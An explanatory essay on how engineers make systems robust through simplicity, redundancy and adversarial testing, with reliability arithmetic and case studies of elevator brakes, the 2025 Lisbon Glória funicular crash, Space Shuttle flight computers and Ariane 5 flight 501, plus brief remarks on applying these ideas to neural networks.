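# Simplicity, Redundancy and Adversarial Testing: How Engineers Make Systems Robust, and What Carries Over to Neural Networks

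## The three principles and the arithmetic behind them

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does its specified job for a stated time under stated conditions. Its robustness is how well it keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers built or tested it for, including during an attack. Engineers who build dangerous machines have long used the same three principles to pursue both. They keep critical parts simple, so that less can break and people can check what is there. They add redundancy, which means providing more than one way to do a job in case one fails. An elevator car, for example, hangs from several ropes and also carries a brake that grips its rails. They also use adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a system fail before anyone relies on it.

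Researchers have since tried to apply these principles to neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. How far they apply depends largely on elementary probability and on whether its assumptions hold.

Machines can fail because of random faults, design faults or attacks, and the three principles do not help equally with all of them. A random fault comes from wear, damage or chance and affects one copy of a part but not the others, as when a single rope frays. A design fault is a mistake in the design, so every identical copy has it. If a programmer writes a wrong formula, installing the program on three computers puts the wrong formula on all three. An attack is a deliberate attempt to find and use whatever makes the system fail. Backups protect well against random faults but, if they are identical copies, give almost no protection against design faults. Simplicity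 helps with both, since a small design has fewer parts to wear out and fewer places where a mistake can go unnoticed. A small design also leaves an attacker fewer openings, and engineers can use adversarial testing to look for the ones that remain.

### Why fewer parts help

Suppose a machine needs every one of its parts. Engineers call this a series system. If the parts fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, the reliability of the machine is the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

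R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a machine needs all 100 of its parts to work and each part has a reliability of 0.999, the machine's reliability is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so nearly one machine in ten fails within the stated time. With 1,000 such parts, reliability falls to about 0.37. Cutting the count from 100 to 50 raises reliability from about 0.905 to about 0.951, which removes roughly half the failures without improving any part.

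Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, accordingly treated redundancy as a supplement to two "cardinal principles" of reliable design, which were to use the most reliable components and the least complexity that the job allows. Their example was a military or space computer that had to run for about a hundred hours, roughly the average time before a computer of that period failed. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running that long without a failure is about 37%. To reach 95% without redundancy, every component would have had to last twenty times as long.

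### Backups and voting

The benefit of a backup is easy to compute when one working part is enough and a failed part simply stops. Two independent parts that each fail with probability q both fail with probability q². If q is one in a thousand, q² is one in a million. *Safe Design Principles*, a section of the online textbook AI Safety Book, gives a similar example: a suspension-bridge cable has so many wires that a few can snap without bringing down the bridge.

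Computers and instruments pose a harder problem, because a faulty one often keeps running and gives a wrong answer. A ship's navigator with two clocks that disagree knows something is wrong but not which clock to believe. With three, the navigator can go with the two that agree. In the electronic version, called triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same computation and a voting circuit passes on the majority output.

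If each module works with probability r, independently of the others, and the voter never fails, the system works when all three modules work (probability r³) or when exactly two do (probability 3r²(1 − r)). The sum is

R = 3r² − 2r³

| Reliability of one module | Reliability of the two-out-of-three vote |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.999997 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 |

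Redundancy cuts failures by a larger factor when the modules are already reliable. At r = 0.99 the vote cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. At r = 0.9 the factor is much smaller, and below 0.5 the vote is worse than a single module, because a majority of bad modules is then more likely than a majority of good ones.

The hundred-hour computer survives its mission with probability 0.37. Because this is below one half, flying three such computers and taking a vote would lower the reliability to about 0.31. Lyons and Vanderkulk avoided this by dividing the computer into modules, tripling each module and putting voters between them. Each small module is very likely to survive, so voting raises its reliability, and by their figures 60 modules are enough to bring the whole machine's reliability to 0.95.

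Finer division would always help if voters were perfect, but voters can fail too. When Lyons and Vanderkulk gave the voting circuitry of each module a reliability of 0.999, the computer's reliability peaked at 0.988, with about 1,000 modules. Past that point, failures in the added voters outweighed the benefit of more voting, and with ever finer division the reliability would fall towards zero. The most reliable design was also six times the size of the original computer, and half of it was voting circuits, while a design with 67 modules reached 0.95 at 3.2 times the original size. The principle of simplicity therefore also applies within a redundant machine, because a voter is worth having only if it is much simpler, and hence much more dependable, than what it votes on.

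### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) had already dropped the assumption of a perfect voter in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He asked whether a machine can be dependable if all its parts, including the voters, are unreliable. In his model, each basic part has the same probability ε of giving a wrong output at each operation, independently of everything else.

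Take a voter whose three inputs are each wrong with probability η. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is the voting formula again, applied to errors. The voter's output is wrong if the voter works and passes on a wrong majority, or if it misfires and reverses a right one. Adding the two cases gives

new error = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A long computation repeats this step many times, so its reliability depends on where the error rate settles. If ε is below 1/6 and the inputs start out right more often than wrong, the error rate settles a little above ε. For example, it settles at around 10% when parts fail 8% of the time. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts to one half however accurate the inputs were, and the output is no better than a coin toss.

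Even in the good case, the machine is no more reliable than one of its parts, because some last part has to produce each output. But voting stops errors from accumulating as the computation gets longer.

The limit of 1/6 comes from a heuristic argument, because not every part of an arbitrary network can receive three independent copies of the same signal. Von Neumann's rigorous proof covers any network without feedback loops, but it requires ε below 0.73%. He then showed that the construction was useless in practice, because it roughly triples the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

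His second method needs fewer parts, and the failure rate of the last part no longer limits its reliability. It carries each signal on a bundle of lines instead of a single line. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means "yes"; if at most 7% are on, it means "no"; anything between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, further parts push the bundle back towards one of the two extremes, and the lines change places at random between stages to keep errors from becoming correlated. He calculated that this works if ε is below 1.07%. For parts that fail 0.5% of the time, the chance that an operation malfunctions is about 3 in 100 with 1,000 lines and below one in a billion with 10,000.

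The technique still required an enormous number of parts. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, and he called the technique impractical with the components of his day. Adding a quarter more lines would have made the machine 1,600 times as reliable. Gains that steep depend on malfunctions being independent, which von Neumann knew was a simplification. He wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network.

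### How shared causes undo the gain

Two pumps in the same room can flood together, and one technician can misadjust both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate parts together. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable all the copies at once, while the rest are independent.

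A system with two channels, either of which is enough to keep it working, fails only when both channels do. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses and all failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each channel's failures instead come from causes that disable both, those shared causes produce a joint failure with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. Independent failures add (0.95 × 0.001)², slightly under one in a million. The total is about 5.1 in 100,000, some fifty times the estimate that assumed independence.

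Almost all of that total is the shared term, which adding more copies doesn't reduce. A third identical channel would shrink the independent term to about one in a billion but leave the shared term at 5 in 100,000. Making each channel ten times as reliable, with the same β, makes joint failures ten times rarer, not the hundred times that squaring would suggest. Engineers can reduce the shared term faster by lowering β itself, for instance by putting the channels in different rooms, or by diversity, which means designing, writing or training them differently so that they share fewer faults.

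The 5% is a round number for illustration, but measurements exist for some equipment. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used records from American nuclear power plants for 2006 to 2020. They estimated that about 1.07% of failure events in pairs of motor-driven pumps disabled both pumps. Each of these events counts once but involves two pump failures, so the figure corresponds to a β of roughly 2%. If each pump failed once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together about 2 times in 100,000, still about twenty times the independent estimate.

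The share also depends on the cause. It was 1.52% for failures that came from design, manufacture or installation, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environmental causes such as heat or debris. Ma and colleagues consider the figures by cause less certain because those figures combine data from dissimilar equipment.

Software is the extreme case, because identical copies of a program make the same mistakes when given the same inputs. For design faults, β is therefore close to 1, and two channels fail together about as often as a single channel fails, so the figures in the voting table do not apply to faults such as a wrong formula.

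### What testing can establish

As equipment improves, its failure rate gets harder to measure. Common-cause events of all degrees in American nuclear records fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become more difficult because there are fewer failures to count.

When a system passes every test, we can still calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If it fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n straight passes would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

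*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can conclude, at that level of confidence, only that its risk is at most 3%.

The rule makes very low failure rates hard to demonstrate by testing. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of one failure in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and if the system changes during testing, the earlier trials may no longer apply. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine more than 340,000 years and ten thousand machines 34 years. Claims this strong have to rest partly on something other than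 testing the whole system, such as a design simple enough to analyse, or separate tests of the parts together with good evidence that the parts fail independently.

The tests must also resemble actual use, and an attacker deliberately violates this condition. If a filter gives the wrong answer on one in a billion of its possible inputs, a million randomly chosen tests would miss the flaw 99.9% of the time, and the filter would be nearly perfect for ordinary users. But an attacker who finds one of the bad inputs can send it every time, making the filter fail 100% of the time even though its average over all inputs hasn't changed. Identical backups don't help, because an input that defeats one copy defeats the rest.

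Adversarial testers therefore search for failures instead of sampling inputs at random. Finding one failure proves that a weakness exists. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because no formula like 3/n converts it into a bound. Its value depends on how the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the system compare with those of later attackers.

### What is different about neural networks

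A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Large networks have billions of weights. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to tell a dog from a wolf, and those rules are hard to work out from the weights.

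A complete specification, which states precisely what the system must and must not do, is usually missing too. An engineer can write down the speed at which an elevator's brake must grip, but no one can write down which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and that is much of the reason for learning from examples. Without a specification, it is not always clear what counts as a failure, and so what a reliability figure measures.

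The arithmetic still applies to neural networks if the parts are chosen carefully. Multiplying reliabilities across weights makes no sense, because no single weight has a job of its own that it either does or fails to do. A whole network can be a part, but a second copy of it will make the same mistake on the same input, just as a second copy of a program would. Networks trained separately end up with different weights, but they may share many of their errors if they learned from similar examples, and engineers have to measure how many. A network's accuracy on a set of test images is an average over inputs of that sort, so it doesn't limit how often the network can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make it fail.

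## Elevators and the Glória funicular

Factory hoists of the early 1850s were platforms hanging from a rope, and if the rope broke, the platform fell with anyone on it. Elisha Otis, a factory mechanic in Yonkers, New York, gave his hoist a brake that engaged automatically when the rope broke. Elevator builders have since added several more layers of protection. The Glória funicular in Lisbon crashed on 3 September 2025, killing 16 people. It also had brakes designed to engage when its cable failed, but they were too weak to hold the car.

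### Otis's brake

Otis mounted a steel wagon spring across the top of the platform and tied the hoisting rope to it, according to American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025). While the rope holds the platform, the platform's weight keeps the spring bent and its ends clear of the notched rails on either side. If the rope breaks, the spring straightens and forces two iron teeth into the notches. The platform drops an inch or two and stops. Normal lowering doesn't set off the brake, because the rope still carries the weight.

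Scientific American's *Hold the Elevator* (2013), which draws on the magazine's own description from November 1854, describes a different linkage. The taut rope pulls a rod, which turns a set of levers that hold two hinged catches away from toothed racks. In both accounts, the brake is on by default and only a taut rope keeps it off, so it needs neither power nor an alert operator at the moment of failure.

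Engineers call such a design fail-safe, but it protects only against the failure that triggers it. The brake does not stop a car that runs too fast on an intact rope. A cracked spring or a worn tooth could also go unnoticed until the rope broke.

Few people bought the hoist until Otis showed it at the New York Crystal Palace, the hall of America's first world's fair. He rode a platform loaded with barrels and packing cases to about thirty feet above the crowd and had an assistant cut the rope. Scientific American and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' profile *Elisha Graves Otis* date the event to 1854. American Heritage says Otis repeated the demonstration from time to time, and the only year it gives is 1853, when the hall was built.

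The rope-cutting was an adversarial test, since Otis stood on the platform and deliberately caused the failure the brake was designed for. It was also a sales demonstration. He chose the load, the height and the moment, and a clean cut above a slow platform is probably the easiest case for a brake that responds to a sudden loss of tension.

A test at the Parker House hotel in Boston in 1879 exposed a design fault. The car fitted its shaft closely so that, if it fell, it would compress the air below and land softly. But the experimenters had left out the vents that would let some of the air escape. When they cut the rope, the pressure blew out the shaft doors and the car hit the bottom, injuring all eight people aboard. In Chicago the next year, a similar car dropped 109 feet and its passengers walked out unhurt. The builders of the Woolworth Building, completed in 1913, dropped a test car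 carrying a glass of water instead of people.

### The layers of a modern elevator

Otis's brake was suitable only for slow hoists, because abruptly stopping a car descending at several hundred feet a minute would injure the people in it. In 1878 his son Charles invented a brake that responded to speed and stopped the car gradually. It was less simple than the original, and according to American Heritage the later brakes were less certain to work. Accidents remained common. In 1912 the New York Tribune cited data on 2,671 people injured or killed by American elevators in three years. Part of the problem, according to American Heritage, was that Otis's competitors used inferior safety devices.

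Most tall buildings use traction elevators, in which several parallel ropes run from the top of the car over a grooved wheel, called a sheave, and down to a counterweight. A motor turns the sheave, and friction between the grooves and the ropes moves the car.

Elevator codes express the strength of the ropes as a factor of safety. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* uses three quantities: the breaking strength of one rope (S), the number of runs of rope under load (N) and the largest static load that the car and its passengers put on the ropes (W). The factor is

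f = S × N / W

and the required minimum depends on the speed of the ropes. For illustration, take six ropes that each break at 50 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of five tonnes, and that together carry 25 kilonewtons. Their factor is 12, and if one rope snaps, the other five still have a factor of 10.

Several ropes therefore protect against a break in one of them, but much less against a problem that affects them all, such as a worn sheave or an order for the wrong type of rope. Each rope also depends on the fastenings at its ends. California requires standard sockets to be strong enough that the rope breaks before the socket visibly deforms, and other fastenings to hold at least 80% of the rope's breaking strength. With a fastening that holds only 80%, the safety factor in the example falls from 12 to 9.6.

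A car can also run too fast while all its ropes are intact, and the governor responds to this as well as to a free fall. Elevator World's *Maintenance on New Equipment Designs*, a training article for technicians, describes how it works. The governor is a speed detector with its own rope, which usually moves with the car. When the car exceeds a set speed, the governor opens a switch that stops the elevator electrically. It also has a mechanical trip that clamps the governor rope. As the car keeps moving, the clamped rope pulls a linkage that presses wedges on the car against the guide rails until friction stops the car. The wedges and linkage are called the safety gear.

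Unlike Otis's brake, this safety gear engages only when the governor rope pulls it. An event in the shaft that cut both the hoist ropes and the governor rope would let the car fall, even if the wedges were undamaged. Extra hoist ropes would not help if the same event cut them too. Otis's spring would have stopped the car, because it responds directly to the loss of the hoist rope.

Some parts that prevent false activation can also disable the protection. On most cars that travel at 1.7 metres per second or more, a device called a releasing carrier holds the governor rope steady so that ordinary acceleration doesn't set the safety gear. Over the years the carrier can seize, and then the gear may not set at all. Dirt can cause failures in several parts. Mixed with oil and moisture, it cakes in the governor's groove, which has to grip the rope on many newer elevators. Debris can also jam the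 wedges. Newer elevators without a machine room have their governors in the shaft, where more dirt collects.

None of these faults affects a normal ride, so inspectors have to look for them. They typically test the governor and safety gear every year with an empty car and every five years with a full load. Suppose a releasing carrier has a 1% chance of seizing in any year. With a yearly test, a seizure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the protection is missing about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 2.5% if the test is every five years. If nobody ever tests the carrier, there is about an 18% chance that it has seized after twenty years.

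Some of the tests are more realistic than others. In the yearly test, technicians run the empty car at a slow inspection speed and trip the governor by hand. The five-year test uses a full load at normal speed. Only the acceptance test, done before the elevator enters regular service, engages the safety gear on a fully loaded car moving faster than its normal speed. Inspectors then measure the scratches the wedges left on the rails and compare the length of the slide with a table in the code. The yearly and five-year tests can find a seized part, but they check stopping power under milder conditions than a real fall.

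Testing can even introduce a fault. Some elevators have a second governor for the counterweight, and technicians tie one governor back with wire while they test the other. If they forget to remove the wire, the test leaves the elevator less safe than before.

At the bottom of the shaft is a buffer, a spring or oil-filled cylinder that cushions a car running past the lowest floor. It is the most independent of the layers because it works without the ropes or the governor, but it can stop a car only up to a certain speed. Stopping from speed v at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a. At a deceleration equal to gravity, a car moving at 1.7 metres per second stops in about 15 centimetres, while one that had fallen freely for 30 metres would need another 30 metres. The buffer therefore depends on the other layers to limit the car's speed. ASME's *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators*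 (2004), an American model code, sets both a maximum tripping speed for governors and minimum strokes for buffers.

### Why the funicular's brakes did not hold

The Glória funicular climbs 45 metres along a street in central Lisbon, with an average gradient of 18%. GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), which Portugal's air and rail accident investigators published three days after the crash, describes two cars of about 14 tonnes each, with room for 42 passengers, connected by a single cable that ran under the street and around a large wheel at the top. Each car balanced the other, so the motors in the cars only had to overcome friction and any difference in passenger load.

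Each car had an air-powered brake, which pressed eight shoes against steel rails in the cable slot, and a hand brake, which pressed a block against every wheel. Two mechanisms were designed to apply the air brake at full force if the cable failed. One, at the cable's attachment to the car, responded to the loss of pull, much as Otis's spring did. The other, at the top wheel, detected the loss of load and cut the power to both cars, and the power cut applied their air brakes.

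On 3 September the cars had travelled about six metres when the cable gave way inside its fixing under the upper car. The power cut-off worked as designed, and the driver immediately applied both the air brake and the hand brake, but the car kept accelerating. It left the rails on a bend about 170 metres from its starting point and hit a building at an estimated 60 kilometres per hour. This all took less than 50 seconds. The lower car rolled back about ten metres and stopped past the end of its track.

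GPIAAF concluded from early evidence that the brakes could not stop a moving car unless the cable balanced it against the other car. The brakes were therefore not a backup if the cable failed.

When one car is full and the other empty, the imbalance pulls downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 0.6 tonnes, and the brakes of both cars can resist it. A full car that has lost its cable pulls with a force equal to the weight of about 3 tonnes, more than five times as much, and has only its own brakes. These are rough estimates based on GPIAAF's figures, assuming 75 kilograms per person. The funicular had two automatic triggers, but both set off the same brake, which was adequate only while the cable held.

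Testing the emergency brake on a loaded car that the cable wasn't holding would probably have revealed the problem. According to BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*, the preliminary report of 20 October 2025 found that nobody had ever tested the brake. Elevator inspectors, by contrast, routinely check that the safety gear can stop a full car.

### How an unsuitable cable passed every check

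A simple overload is unlikely to explain the cable's failure. The cable had a nominal breaking strength of about 68 tonnes, more than twenty times the pull of a full car on the average slope, and had been in place for 337 days of a planned life of 600. The preliminary report found that the strands had broken gradually and in several different ways, according to O Cidadão's *Cabo do elevador da Glória não respeitava especificações*. The investigators still had to establish the mechanism through laboratory analysis.

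Daily visual inspections could not have found the damage, because nobody could see that part of the cable without taking the fixing apart. It is also unclear how carefully the inspectors followed the routine. In its first note, GPIAAF accepted that a worker had done the inspection on the morning of the accident and found nothing wrong. GPIAAF was more doubtful in its preliminary report. The log recorded that day's inspections as done, but there was evidence that they had not taken place in the period stated, according to The Portugal News (2025).

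The cable also did not meet the specification that Carris, the municipal company that runs the funicular, had set for the Glória line, and it was not certified for carrying people. *Lisbon funicular cable uncertified, did not comply with specs says report* (ECO News, 2025) recounts that Carris had sent potential suppliers the specification for a different machine, the Santa Justa lift, and had not noticed the error. According to the BBC, nobody tested the cable before installation and Carris's engineers did not oversee the work. The investigators blamed several accumulated failures in buying, accepting and using the cable. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, quoted their judgment that the company's internal controls were not "sufficient or adequate" to prevent or detect these failures.

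Purchase, acceptance and installation each offer a chance to catch a mistake, but these chances are not independent if each step relies on the one before it. A delivery that matches a mistaken order passes any check against that order. Outside supervision was also weak. GPIAAF found that the national transport institute did not supervise the funicular. An accredited body inspected it during major repairs every four years, but only because Carris had arranged the inspections itself.

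An external audit later found a further mismatch, between the cable and its fixings. CATIM, a technical centre for Portugal's metalworking industry, wrote the audit reports in October and November 2025, and opposition councillors received them a year later. According to Diário de Notícias' *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026), the cable's certificates ruled out using it with a swivel, yet the fixings on the Glória cars had swivels. CATIM also found no evidence that anyone had tested the cable magnetically after its installation in 2024.

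The investigators wrote in their preliminary report that they could not yet tell whether the cable's non-compliance had contributed to the break, and that other factors must have been involved. Cables of the same type had been used on the line for 601 days without incident, which is weak evidence that the type was safe but a good reason to look for an additional cause. Carris (2025) emphasised the same uncertainty in its own statement and added that the purchase had taken place under an earlier board.

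The Santa Justa lift also used a non-compliant type of cable, but its car hung from twelve of them. CATIM judged that system more than redundant and found its fastenings secure in all operating conditions. Any fault in the cable type would affect all twelve, but if one cable broke gradually, the other eleven would carry the load. On the Glória line, a gradual break in the cable left the car relying on brakes that could not hold it.

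GPIAAF had planned to finish its final report by September 2026 but now expects to publish it around the end of March 2027. Sol (2026) attributed the delay to the complexity of the tests. Little documentation exists for the cars of the Glória and its sister line, the Lavra, which are the only ones of their kind in the world. The investigators have so far had to work out the design from the machinery, using the Lavra as a working model. They have commissioned separate studies of the cable and its fixing, the braking systems, the grip of the brakes on rails and wheels, and the electrical circuit.

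GPIAAF's investigators have already recommended that Carris keep its funiculars closed until independent specialists reassess the cable fixings and the brakes. This was one of six recommendations they formally issued in November 2025. By August 2026 they considered the actions Carris reported to be in line with the recommendations addressed to it, according to Diário de Notícias' *GPIAAF formaliza recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* (2026). But TVI/CNN Portugal reported in December that none of the six had been fully carried out when GPIAAF closed its annual report. Only the Graça funicular has reopened so far, and the Glória remains closed. In its reply, Carris rejected any suggestion that the Graça had returned to service without the necessary technical guarantees, according to Diário de Notícias' *Carris garante que Funicular da Graça reabriu com todas as certificações*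 (2026).

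## Flight computers and separately written software

Spacecraft and airliners carry several copies of the computers that steer them, so that one can fail without causing a crash. The copies protect against a cracked joint or a dead chip, but they all run the same program and so share its mistakes. Engineers have also tried to protect against these mistakes by having separate teams write programs for the same job, hoping the teams will make different ones. They call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. It reduces failures, but by much less than multiplying the versions' failure rates would suggest.

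### How the Shuttle's computers voted

The Space Shuttle could not fly without its computers. When an astronaut moved the control stick, sensors measured the movement, and the computers used the measurements to command the engines and control surfaces. During ascent and landing, four of the five identical computers ran the same program, which IBM had written.

Garman (1981) explained in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* why NASA chose four computers. The Shuttle had to keep all its capabilities after one failure and return safely after a second. A majority vote takes three computers, so the Shuttle needed four to have three left after the first failure.

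IBM's engineers told Spector and Gifford in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984) that the most important votes took place in the machinery that moved the control surfaces. Four hydraulic ports, each commanded by a different computer, pushed on the same steel bar. If one computer sent a wrong command, the other three ports overpowered its port. If the difference in pressure lasted long enough, the mechanism bypassed the odd port and the other three regained their full force. A steel bar is a much simpler voter than a computer. Explosive devices used electrical votes. The boosters ignited only if at least three computers agreed, but two were enough to separate them after lift-off.

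The computers also checked one another. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) described the method before the Shuttle flew. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the sum to the others. If a computer received two wrong sums in a row from another, it voted against that computer, and two such votes lit a warning for the crew. The comparison used less than 0.2% of the processor's capacity and caught almost every failure that affected the output.

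With only two computers left, voting could no longer identify the faulty one, so the computers had to rely on self-tests. The tests quick enough to run in flight covered about 89% of the critical hardware in the central processor. Sklaroff calculated that if self-tests found the faulty computer only half the time, two computers would be no safer than one. With perfect self-tests, the chance of losing the whole set would be 5.5 times lower.

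A real random fault soon occurred in the first free flight of the landing tests. A Boeing 747 released a Shuttle in the air, and a cracked solder joint in one computer began to open and close. The computer mixed good data with errors for about 0.4 seconds before the other three excluded it. The Shuttle handled well on the remaining three, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design, and the crew landed safely.

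Voting of this kind works only if healthy computers produce the same output. IBM's engineers had considered letting each computer work from its own sensors, but the computers could then have issued conflicting commands. For example, if one calculated an altitude of 100.5 miles close to orbit and another calculated 99.5, one might command the nose up and the other down, and the commands would cancel out. So the engineers gave all four computers exactly the same data and synchronized them to within 150 microseconds. As a result, a programming mistake would produce the same wrong output in all four computers at once, and voting would not detect it.

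### The backup program and the first launch

A panel that reviewed plans for the landing tests considered this an unnecessary risk. According to Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, the panel worried about the complexity of the synchronization and the lack of direct manual control. NASA therefore added a separately written program, the Backup Flight System, to the fifth computer, which had been planned only for non-critical work.

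Testing could not have ruled out a serious mistake in the main program. The program had more than 400,000 words of code by the first orbital flight, and Humphrey and Price, two NASA engineers, estimated that testing every combination of its branches would take more than 10,000 years. NASA considered commissioning a complete second version but decided it would cost too much, so the backup would do only what was needed to reach a safe orbit or land.

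Rockwell, which built the Shuttle, was responsible for the backup and wrote it with two other contractors. They used a different operating system from IBM's, but the same requirements, programming language, compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) and type of computer. A mistake in any of these shared elements could have affected both programs. In one test, the primary and backup results agreed closely, but both were wrong. Chevers wrote that the error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the backup team did more of its own analysis afterward.

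The backup also became more complex. The version for the landing tests had about 12,000 words, including its ground checks, and NASA planned to remove it once the primary system had proved reliable. The version for orbital flight also had to navigate and guide the Shuttle, and it grew to almost 100,000 words. NASA kept it beyond the test flights because engineers were still changing the primary program and finding errors in it.

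Only the crew could switch to the backup, by pressing a button on the control stick. They generally had about ten seconds to do so, but would have had only 0.4 seconds if the primary system swung the engine nozzles to their limits when air pressure on the vehicle was greatest. That is hardly enough time to notice a problem and press a button. By 1984 no crew had needed the backup on a mission.

The backup had to follow the data that the primary computers requested from the sensors so that it could take over at any time. It also had to be protected from a failing primary system, so it ignored any data line on which a request arrived at an unexpected time. The backup gave every task a fixed time slot, while IBM's primary program ran the most urgent task first and could delay the rest. IBM adapted its program to make the requests regular, but a few repeating tasks kept their own timing.

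On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup, but it did not synchronize with the primary system. NASA postponed the launch by two days.

The cause was a mistake in how the first primary computer started up. The program needed the current time to choose when its repeating tasks would start. It usually took the time from the first entry in its queue of scheduled tasks, because four separate clocks would have given slightly different readings. At the first start-up, the queue was supposed to be empty, and the program would read the clock instead. But a change in 1978 left an entry in the queue, and a change in 1979 moved that entry's time from 50 milliseconds in the future to 80.

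From then on, each time someone switched on the first computer, there was a 1 in 67 chance that the program would treat its chosen start time as already past and postpone the tasks by one cycle. This happened about 30 hours before the scheduled launch. Nearly all the tasks moved together, so the primary system worked normally. But the task that collected commands from the ground kept its original timing, so it ran one cycle ahead of the rest. The backup treated that task's requests as noise and ignored two of the four groups of data lines.

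Engineers cleared the problem by switching the computers off and on again. They didn't work out the full cause until about eight hours after the launch, and they reproduced the fault in the laboratory on the 75th attempt. By the 3/n rule, about 200 complete start-ups would have given a 95% chance of seeing it. But most simulations began from a saved state to save time, and the fault appeared only with the real telemetry equipment. Garman wrote that the fault had apparently occurred in one laboratory about four months before the flight and that the testers could not repeat it.

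According to Chevers, later analysis showed that the mission could have flown safely with the mismatch. In this case, the backup delayed a flight that the primary system could have completed by itself. *Computers in Spaceflight*, a NASA history, describes managing the Shuttle's redundancy as a large problem in itself. Garman reported that people in the project still debated whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall, since it protected against shared software faults but made the system more complex. He added that almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable with the backup there.

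### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 had no separately written backup for the units that measured its movement. It broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a single conversion of a number.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement and passed the results to the main computer, which steered the engines. The units had identical hardware and software and ran in parallel. If the active unit failed, the main computer switched to the standby.

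Each unit calculated a quantity related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. About 37 seconds into the flight, the value was too large to convert, and the program had no instructions for handling an error in that conversion. The unit then reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor, as its specification required after any error.

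The main computer could not switch to the standby, because the standby had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The active unit had sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data, and it swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters from the main stage, and the separation triggered the self-destruct system.

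The calculation that failed was part of a function that aligned the units on the ground, and it had no purpose after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane 4, that function kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode so that the ground crew could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it to avoid changing software that had worked well.

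The engineers had also checked for overflows and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, both to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That belief was wrong for horizontal velocity on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables.

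The Board attributed the decision to shut down the processor to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit damaged by a random fault makes sense because the other unit is almost certainly healthy. But a second unit does not protect against an overflow that the trajectory makes inevitable, since both units run the same code on nearly the same measurements. On flight 501, the shutdown rule switched off both units even though their hardware was working.

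Engineers also never tested the units with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, although they did test them against harsher physical conditions than they expected on the rocket. The simulations of a complete flight used software models in place of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for leaving them out, but thought it risky to assume that tests of the units alone, or their record on Ariane 4, had validated them for the new rocket. A ground test that fed the units simulated accelerations while a turntable moved them would have exposed the fault.

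A second unit with separately written software might have helped, because another team might have protected the conversion or calculated the value differently. But separate teams cannot be relied on to correct mistakes in a specification they share, and this one omitted the trajectory and required the processor to stop after any error.

### Varying the hardware or the program

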